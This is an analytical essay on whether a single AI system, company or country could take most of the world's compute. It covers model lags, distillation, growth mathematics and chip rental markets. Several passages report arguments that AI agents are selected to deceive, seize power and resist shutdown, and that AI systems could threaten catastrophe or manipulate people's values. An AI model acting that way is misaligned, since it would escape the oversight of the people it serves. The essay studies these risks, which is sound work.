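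The leader can try to block distillation by keeping its best model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 also ranked first among open-weight models in other tests.

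Other leading companies' models may have made the restriction less effective. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in cyber ability that April, and US agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. If the agencies are right, one company could not prevent distillation by restricting its own model while another was selling access to a comparable one.

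### How much of the catching up is distillation?

The allegation against Z.ai comes from a September advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which also names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, often sent via proxy services that hide who is asking. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

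Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

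The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies found the outputs useful, but they don't show how good the companies' models would have been without distillation. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

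Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of how much distillation helps. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation reduces the compute it needs by a factor of three, that closes about half of the gap, measured in doublings of compute. A factor of five closes about 70 percent. On those numbers, distillation could be the largest single reason that followers keep up, and better engineering could still account for a good deal, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

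### Independent discovery

A rival that can't copy or imitate the leader has to do the research itself, and should expect to spend roughly as much as the leader did, or more if its researchers make worse guesses. Epoch AI expects companies with less compute to innovate more slowly, if anything, because testing ideas takes chips and richer companies can outbid others for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Still, having little compute gives developers some reason to be inventive, and DeepSeek has found several ways to make models cheaper.

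The other leading companies are in a much better position, since they have the chips and are already working on the same problems. In October 2026, Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. One of these companies would probably be the first rival to build a system equal to the leader's human-level one. Most published lags are between open-weight models and closed ones, so they may overstate how long the leader would be alone.

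Independent research is also the only one of these methods that can put a follower in front.

### Measured lags

The usual measure of the gap between an open-weight model and closed models is D − T, where D is the date the open-weight model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or better score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap this way.

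*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

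Cybersecurity has the most separate measurements. AISI used 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5, the closed model, dates from June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's open weights date from November.

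| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Its own general index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | New simulated networks | December 2026 | About 5 months |

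#### Why the figures differ

Followers catch up faster at some tasks than at others, so a single result is easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly, nearly twice the lag on the general index. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with a Moonshot model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the cyber lag Barry measured that autumn was still within Amodei's range.

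The six-to-seven-month figure Barry published also differs from Raschka's three months partly because of a newer model. When Barry published, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says open models repeatedly close one gap just as the leaders open another. For example, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but by then OpenAI had announced o1.

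The estimated lag can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Training on test questions and distillation can both inflate scores on public benchmarks, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for work that no benchmark covers.

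Studies also differ in which models they count as followers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

All these figures measure past lags, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast, and extending a trend line is a poor way to make one. In June 2026, Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the lag would be zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another of the company's indexes. Dborin had also checked 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag was just under five months and wasn't shrinking.

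### What a lag in months leaves out

Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that seems to be three months behind is really six months behind. AISI mentions that Claude Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, is not Anthropic's most capable model. Rivals can have unreleased models too, but a developer that publishes its weights soon after training has less unreleased capability.

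A rival with an equal model may also have far fewer copies of it. With a tenth of the company's chips, the rival can run 52,000 copies against the company's 520,000. The imbalance between countries is similar. According to Stewart, 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Cheaper models make up for some of this. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far in the simulated attack.

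The leader's advantage in ability depends on how fast it is improving. If its ability doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.19-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.19-fold | 3 months |
| 5.5 months | 1.46-fold | 6 weeks |
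| 1 month | 8-fold | About a week |

If AI ability doubles every year, a follower three months behind has 84 percent of the leader's ability, but if it doubles every month, the same lag leaves the follower with only an eighth. To stay at 84 percent, the follower would have to catch up within about a week, which is impossible if its training run takes three months. It would have to obtain the leader's weights or find a much faster way to train.

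The middle row uses a measured growth rate. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted a trend to these measurements and found that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months, which works out to a 1.74-fold difference in task length.

A lag of only a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leaders in cyber ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because the large jumps in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came during those months.

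Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks of less than eight hours, so customers with such tasks might as well choose the cheaper model. The leader has an advantage in longer and harder work, including AI research. A leader with better models and more chips to run them could use both to improve faster, and Epoch AI expects this to become important within a few years. The follower could then fall further behind in ability even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same.

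## The argument that the fastest-growing system ends up with most resources

If the dominance claim is right, the system that reinvests the largest share of its gains in growth will hold a rising share of the world's compute. Whether this happens depends mainly on how a system's growth rate changes with its size, and on whether its rivals can start reinvesting as much.

### Growth at constant rates

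If two systems each grow at a constant rate, the ratio between their sizes changes by the same factor every year. Suppose a company focused on expansion starts with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruples it every year, while everyone else's compute triples. The ratio of the company's compute to everyone else's starts at 1 to 4 and rises by a third each year.

To own half of all compute, the company needs that ratio to grow fourfold, which takes log 4 ÷ log (4/3), or about 4.8 years. To own 99 percent, it needs the ratio to grow 396-fold, to 99 to 1, which takes about 21 years. Even a company that began with 2 percent would reach each milestone only a little under nine years later.

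The arithmetic is correct, but a small advantage matters only after an enormous amount of growth. In the table, everyone else's compute triples each year, which is close to the recent growth of the world's AI computing capacity.

| The company's annual growth | Years from 20 percent to half | Years to 99 percent | Everyone else's growth by the time the company has half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
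| 3.03-fold | 139 | 601 | More than 10⁶⁶-fold |
| 3.3-fold | 14.5 | 63 | 9 million-fold |
| 4-fold | 4.8 | 21 | 200-fold |
| 6-fold | 2 | 8.6 | 9-fold |

The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a company that grows 1 percent faster than its rivals will run out of atoms long before it has half the compute. Even in the original example, everyone else's compute would have to grow about 8 billion-fold before the company reached 99 percent. If growth stopped after ten years, the company would have 82 percent. The argument therefore works only if growth rates differ greatly or growth continues for a very long time.

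### When growth depends on size

Constant growth rates are a special case of a model used by scientists who study the origin of life. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* credits the model to the biologists Szathmáry and Maynard Smith. In this model, a population of size x grows at a rate of k × xᵖ. The constant k sets how fast a population of a given size grows, and *The monetary growth order* (2012) calls p the growth order. Each unit of the population adds k × xᵖ⁻¹, so as the population gets larger, its proportional growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

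#### Growth order below 1

Rivals with the same k approach equal shares if p is below 1. Suppose p is 1/2 and k is 2, so that the square root of each system's size rises by 1 every year. Two systems that start at 4 and 1 grow to 100 and 81 after eight years, and the leader's share of the total falls from 80 percent to 55 percent.

A system with a higher k still does better, but its advantage is limited. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) summarises the mathematics for two populations in a tank that holds their combined size constant. When p is 1/2, a population with twice its rival's k settles at four times the rival's size. If the rival becomes rare, it grows back. Kamimura and Kaneko call this the survival of everyone.

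#### Growth order of exactly 1

If p is 1, growth is exponential. Rivals with the same k keep their shares indefinitely, and a rival with a higher k eventually holds most of the resources, however small it was at the start. People who argue that one system will dominate usually assume this case.

#### Growth order above 1

When p is above 1, the larger system's share of the combined size approaches 100%, even if its lead starts small and both systems follow the same growth rule. If p is 2, a system that starts at size x₀ has size x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀ × k × t) after t years. The table shows two systems that start at sizes 2 and 1, with k set to 0.1.

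| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 percent |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75 percent |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86 percent |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98 percent |
| 5 | Infinite | 2 | 100 percent |

In the model, the leader's size becomes infinite at year 5, when the rival has only doubled. No real system can grow without limit, so the model must fail before then, but the leader could already be far ahead.

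When p is 2, the winner is the system with the highest product of k and starting size. A rival that starts at half the leader's size needs more than twice the leader's k to overtake it. Kamimura and Kaneko call this the survival of the first. This result supports the conclusion that one system will dominate, but not the prediction that the winner will be the one most eager to expand, since a large company with moderate ambitions could beat a small one that reinvests everything.

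#### Rivals that follow different laws

Competing systems may have different values of p. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) finds that a population with p below 1 can drive out an exponential one (p = 1) but cannot be driven out by it. As the population with p below 1 shrinks, its growth per unit, k × xᵖ⁻¹, rises without limit, so it always recovers. If it also grows fast enough at full size, it drives out the exponential population.

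That result depends on the formula holding for very small populations. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) modelled the chemistry directly in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*. Strands of genetic material stop copying when they pair up with others of their own kind, which happens less often when they are rare. A rare strand therefore grows at a high but finite rate, and an exponential competitor can drive it to extinction. Even when the two kinds coexist, the exponential one takes all of any increase in the total, and it can do so with a lower copying rate than its rivals.

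#### Which law would AI systems follow?

The earlier argument about increasing returns is a reason to expect p above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate is that doubling a company's compute roughly quadruples its output. If the company spends that output on chips at a constant price, p is around 2.

Several of those conditions could fail. A company that tries to buy more chips than factories can make will push up their price, and one that sells more AI labour will push down its own earnings, much as strands hinder others of their own kind. Increasing returns also can't last forever. The world's AI computing capacity has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate since 2022, but outside investors have paid for much of that growth, so it is weak evidence of how fast an AI company would grow on its own earnings.

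### Davidson's argument about countries

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could come to dominate just by growing its economy, without military action. He applies a growth order of 2 to whole economies.

In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. To leave the rest of the world behind, the leading country would need its output to double at least every couple of years. Davidson finds it plausible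 that the most advanced technology possible would allow doublings in weeks.

#### Trade

Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries formed a trading bloc and both sides grew with p = 2, the bloc's output would approach infinity by the time American output had risen by half. Davidson concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output.

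He thinks that is possible. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Once a bloc has a majority of world output, it needs much less growth to reach 99 percent than it would if growth rates were constant. For example, if it starts with 60 percent, p is 2 and both sides have the same k, it will reach 99 percent when its own output has grown about 200-fold and everyone else's has roughly tripled.

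The leader would also have to manage without some of its trading partners. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if growth was already very fast, it might recover within weeks. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

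#### The spread of technology

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the leader has to discover new technologies, while other countries can copy them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. The leader can try to keep its methods secret, but its rivals can train models on the outputs it sells, hack its computers, or buy its robots and take them apart.

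The leader's own companies would make secrecy harder. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human physical labour, most of which are outside any one country. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, because that would be more profitable than waiting for new factories in America. The first robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

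Davidson thinks this would take an unusually determined and well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might attempt it, or an alliance might, to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, expects secrets to become easier to keep, because once AI systems do all the research, no human researcher will know anything worth leaking and a spy will have no research team to join. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world, if it had a long enough head start and faced no attack or severe embargo. But this applies mostly to leaks from laboratories. People could still take apart a robot, and companies would have no new reason to turn down foreign customers.

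Some members of a majority bloc might also oppose leaving the minority behind, for fear of setting a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 people out of 100 leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

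#### Space, and the case of a single company

An economic lead could be temporary, because the leader will stop growing when it reaches the limits of technology and the others will then catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could claim resources in space before that happens. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep its lead even if others matched its technology. Taking energy in proportion to its output would preserve the country's share but not increase it. Its share would grow only if being first or largest let it take more than that.

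Davidson also considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and doubled it every month for nine months would have $512 trillion.

He originally bet against this because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double after human-level AI arrived. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that the better starting point is the more advanced AI that would follow a burst of software progress, which makes the scenario more plausible. He still considers it unlikely, and it assumes that no government intervenes.

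### Selection for expansion

In Davidson's scenario, someone tries to outgrow everyone else. Evolutionary arguments for dominance have a similar conclusion but don't depend on anyone planning it.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists spreading from star to star. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so the first to arrive keeps it, that colonists have different or changeable values, and that each colony decides for itself how to expand. After long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose ancestors moved at the highest average speed they could sustain. Colonists who preferred to stay and enjoy a star may still exist behind the frontier.

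This competition is very wasteful. Colonists accept heavy losses in exchange for speed, so at the frontier only one of the probes launched from a star survives, on average, to found another colony. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered.

The argument does not apply if the colonists can agree to hold back. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom (2004) made a related argument about minds in general, worrying that beings that spend time on art, play and other things we value could lose out to those that only work and reproduce. He thought global coordination, through a singleton, might be the only way to prevent this.

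In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI systems, arguing that competition between companies, and between armed forces, would favour AI agents that deceive people, gain power and resist being switched off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes perform better.

#### What selection needs

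Selection among AI systems requires that they differ in some trait, that later systems inherit the trait from earlier ones, and that the trait affects how fast they spread.

For two types that grow exponentially at rates g₁ and g₂, the first type's share s changes at a rate of s × (1 − s) × (g₁ − g₂). If the first type quadruples each year and the second triples, g₁ − g₂ is ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29 a year. If the first type starts with a 20 percent share, it initially gains about 4.6 percentage points a year. The shares stay constant if either type makes up the whole population or if both grow equally fast.

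AI systems easily meet the requirement for inheritance, since a copy has exactly the same weights as the original. But a developer that doesn't want its million copies to evolve can keep their weights identical, because computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct errors. Most of the variation would come from rival companies training different models and customers adapting them for different jobs.

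Which AI systems grow fastest depends on who decides which ones to run. At present, customers and developers decide, so selection favours models that are useful, or seem useful, rather than models that tend to expand. An accounting model that spent its customers' money on extra copies of itself would probably lose those customers. Hendrycks's concern is more convincing for traits that buyers can't easily see, such as a tendency to exaggerate results, and for systems that people depend on too much to switch off.

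Selection also needs enough generations to act. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, which allows for many generations. If probes travel very long distances instead, there are few generations between the first launch and the last star, and colonists might behave quite differently. This objection is weaker for AI, because developers can produce new versions much faster than colonists can cross space.

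### Expanding first and spending later

A stronger objection to the idea that selection favours systems that value expansion for its own sake is that a system with other aims can expand just as fast while the competition lasts and pursue those aims afterwards.

Shulman made this argument in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can send out the same probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to colonise. A probe already has to carry a huge amount of information, so the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter far less than random delays.

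With unlimited space, even that difference would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the Locusts can benefit much. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but replied that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a person.

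#### The cost of spending on other things

Systems that aren't perfectly patient may still lose little ground. Suppose two systems start at the same size, and one triples every year while the other spends 1 percent of its gains on things other than growth. The second system's continuous growth rate is then 1.0876 a year, compared with 1.0986 for the first. The second would fall to half the size of the first after ln 2 ÷ 0.011, or about 63 years. By then the first would have grown about 10³⁰-fold.

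The final gap depends on total growth, not on how fast it happens. If the system that reinvests everything grows G-fold, one that spends a fraction f on other things ends up G⁻ᶠ times as large as the first.

| Spent on other things | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth | After billionfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 93 percent | 87 percent | 81 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 13 percent |
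| 50 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.003 percent |

*(Size relative to a system that reinvests everything)*

A system that uses half its gains for things other than growth therefore ends up with almost none of the resources it could have had, while one that diverts only a small share keeps most of them.

The preceding figures are for exponential growth. If p is 1/2, a system that spends 1 percent of its resources on things other than growth is never more than about 2 percent smaller than one that spends everything on growth. If p is 2, it is 50 percent smaller by the time the other system has grown a hundredfold, and about 91 percent smaller by the time the other has grown a thousandfold. So if growth accelerates with size, a system that spends even slightly less on growth may fall far behind, and it would have to postpone almost all its other spending to keep up.

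Patience also helps a system only if it can keep what it has won. If it takes as much to defend resources as to acquire them, the system never reaches the point where it can use them for other things. Shulman expected the distances between stars to make defence easier, but data centres on one planet, connected to the same networks, do not have that protection.

### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

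In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about people and AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. He borrowed the term "strategy-stealing" from a proof in game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano assumes that people can use an equivalent of any strategy an AI system might use to gain influence over the long-term future. A group of people with the same resources as the AI system, and equally capable AI systems working for them, should end up with about as much influence, even if they don't yet know what they will want to do with it. If the assumption holds, people who control 90 percent of the world's resources at the start should still control roughly 90 percent later.

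He also listed ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people might not know how to build AI systems that are both capable and trustworthy, and so would have no system to carry out the strategy for them. Some aims may also be easier to pursue than others. For example, it is easier to train a system to increase a company's measured profits than to serve the real interests of the company's owners.

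Other failures come from differences between people and software. People need food and clean air, and a war or an engineered disease could kill them while leaving data centres intact. An AI system that doesn't mind a catastrophe can threaten to cause one, and people may give in to prevent it. People's values can also drift over time, or a persuasive AI system can change them. The group might then keep its resources but use them for something its members would once have rejected.

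People also care about the near future and may want to spend their resources now. Christiano thought this would give competing AI systems a one-time advantage but leave the basic argument intact. This holds under exponential growth, where a group that loses a tenth of its resources once keeps growing at the same rate from a smaller base. But if p is 2, a one-time loss could make the larger side the smaller one and decide the outcome.

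The assumption as a whole has the same problem, because a small system can copy a large system's strategy but not its size. With p above 1, the larger system's share grows even when both do exactly the same things. Christiano's conclusion about shares therefore fits exponential growth best, unless the smaller systems can pool their resources as Davidson's trading countries do.

One critic objected that an AI assistant that defers to people will repeat their mistakes, while an unaligned AI will avoid them. Christiano replied that the assistant wouldn't need detailed instructions. Its user could simply want to gain resources while staying in control, and the assistant could work out how to do this as well as any rival. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an untrustworthy system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

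### Expansion as a means to other ends

A system might expand as fast as it can even if it doesn't value expansion for its own sake. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would have reasons to gather resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from changing, because doing so would help them achieve most goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the final state of each. Resources the agent takes from one region let it do more in others. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total score.

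They then consider a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can take resources there without losing any overall, as when a solar panel repays the energy used to make it. If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every best plan includes acting in that region to gain resources. This is also true if the agent cares a little about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's score by at most 5 points, and the extra resources are worth more than 5 points elsewhere, no best plan leaves the region alone.

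A small example shows how completely an agent can use up a region it doesn't care about. Each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any digit to get a unit of energy, then use that unit to turn a zero into a one. As long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, the agent burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

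Some critics of Omohundro's argument had replied that trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree, but in their model an agent trades only when trading gets it more than taking the resources would. Cooperation therefore depends on the other side being strong enough to make theft unattractive.

The model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment, and handles competition only by assuming that the agent can predict how others will respond. It is therefore better for showing why a very capable maximiser would want resources than for predicting what a particular AI system will do. For example, a copy that has to finish a set of accounts by Friday gains very little from a second data centre. Systems with large, long-term aims have the strongest reasons to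 expand, and at present those are more likely to be companies and governments than the copies they run.

If many systems have long-term aims and understand what growth could do for them, they will all expand at close to full speed, and the one that values expansion for its own sake will have little advantage. This weakens the first premise of the dominance claim, that systems differ in how much they put into growth. It makes the most expansion-focused system less likely to win, but it also means more competition for the same chips and energy. The difference in aims would show later, when further growth uses more resources than it brings in. A system that expanded to cure diseases would then start using its resources for cures, while one that valued expansion for itself would keep looking for more resources to take.

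## Whether one system could obtain most of the world's compute

To outgrow its rivals, a company needs more chips, and the quickest lawful way to get them is to rent them. Suppose the company in the example is the only one with a human-level system. Its copies do skilled work, so a chip that runs them earns more for the company than it could for anyone else. The company can therefore outbid every other customer of the cloud providers, use its profits to rent more chips, and repeat this until it uses nearly all the world's compute. Critics of the late-2024 estimates of copy numbers used this argument against counting only the chips that trained the model.

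DeepSeek's early-2025 service gives some idea of how much a company with a human-level model could afford to pay for chips. Each of DeepSeek's chips generated about 3.9 million tokens an hour, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Suppose a human-level model generated tokens just as fast and needed 1 million of them to do an hour of a software engineer's work, the top of GPT-5's typical range. Each chip would then do almost four hours of engineering work per hour. At $50 an hour, that work would be worth about $190, nearly 100 times the rent.

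If the model needed 100 times as many tokens, the same chip would do only $1.90 worth of work an hour, and the company couldn't cover the rent. It therefore couldn't outbid everyone during the expensive early period that Ord describes, unless it used the chips for unusually valuable work. The margin would also shrink if the model were larger and slower than DeepSeek's, or if the company sold so much engineering that its price fell.

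AI companies already outbid one another on a smaller scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the data centre has as much computing power as about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

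### Why the bidding might stall

Other customers have already booked many of the chips, some under long contracts. The investment firm InterCapital lists a ten-year agreement between Anthropic and Amazon, and a separate one that supplies Anthropic with Google's chips from 2027 through 2031. But contracts would delay the company more than they would stop it, because it could pay customers to give up capacity. And if the world's stock of compute triples every year, today's chips will make up only a ninth of it in two years, so most of the chips the company would want don't exist yet.

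Rivals can book those future chips too. Anthropic's suppliers arranged leases for some of its data centres before they were built. A company that rents chips could also lose them, since its suppliers may want them back. InterCapital reports that either side can leave the Colossus agreement with 90 days' notice.

The company also needs customers who will pay for all this work, and so far customers have adopted AI quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It suggests that coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to cause a burst of demand. A human-level system could cause a larger one.

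Even so, that revenue would not have paid for most of the world's compute. At $2 per chip-hour, renting half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 would have cost about $140 billion a year, and the world has added much more since. Investors could cover the difference for a while if they expected revenue to catch up. Slow adoption by customers is therefore a good reason to expect outbidding to take years rather than months, but not to rule it out.

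Competition from an equal system is a more serious obstacle. If two companies can earn the same amount from each chip, they will bid up the rent until the chips' owners get most of the profit. Human-level copies might then run on most of the world's compute without either company controlling most of it. The leader would have to gain a majority before a rival caught up. Suppose it starts with 20 percent of the world's compute and increases its holdings tenfold a year, while everyone else's triple. It would have 25 percent after three months and about a third after seven. Most measured lags between open-weight and closed models are seven months or less, and the leader's closest rivals are other closed developers.

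Government restrictions add uncertainty about whether one system could obtain most of the world's compute, but they don't clearly make it less likely. A government worried about theft or loss of control might forbid the company to run its system on rented servers, which would end the bidding at once. Or it might reserve chips for a single national project, which would concentrate compute faster than any auction would.

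### Who had the compute at the end of 2025

No developer came close to using half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total between them.

In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five, measured in H100 chip equivalents. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch thinks were in operation worldwide.

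| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 percent |

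The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent. The world total is uncertain as well, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when the makers deliver them, and data centres take time to install them. The total of 16 million assumes a three-month delay. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers would have had about half.

The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and older uses of AI such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. These older uses can be very profitable, so the companies that run them would not necessarily give up their chips to a bidder with a better language model.

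#### Owners and users

These figures measure who uses the compute, but other companies often own it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies. Ownership is much more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

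Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else. It develops its own leading models and designs its own chips, so it could stop renting compute to others and keep it all. It would then give up a large cloud business, which receives about half of its AI compute, and would still have only a quarter of the world's total.

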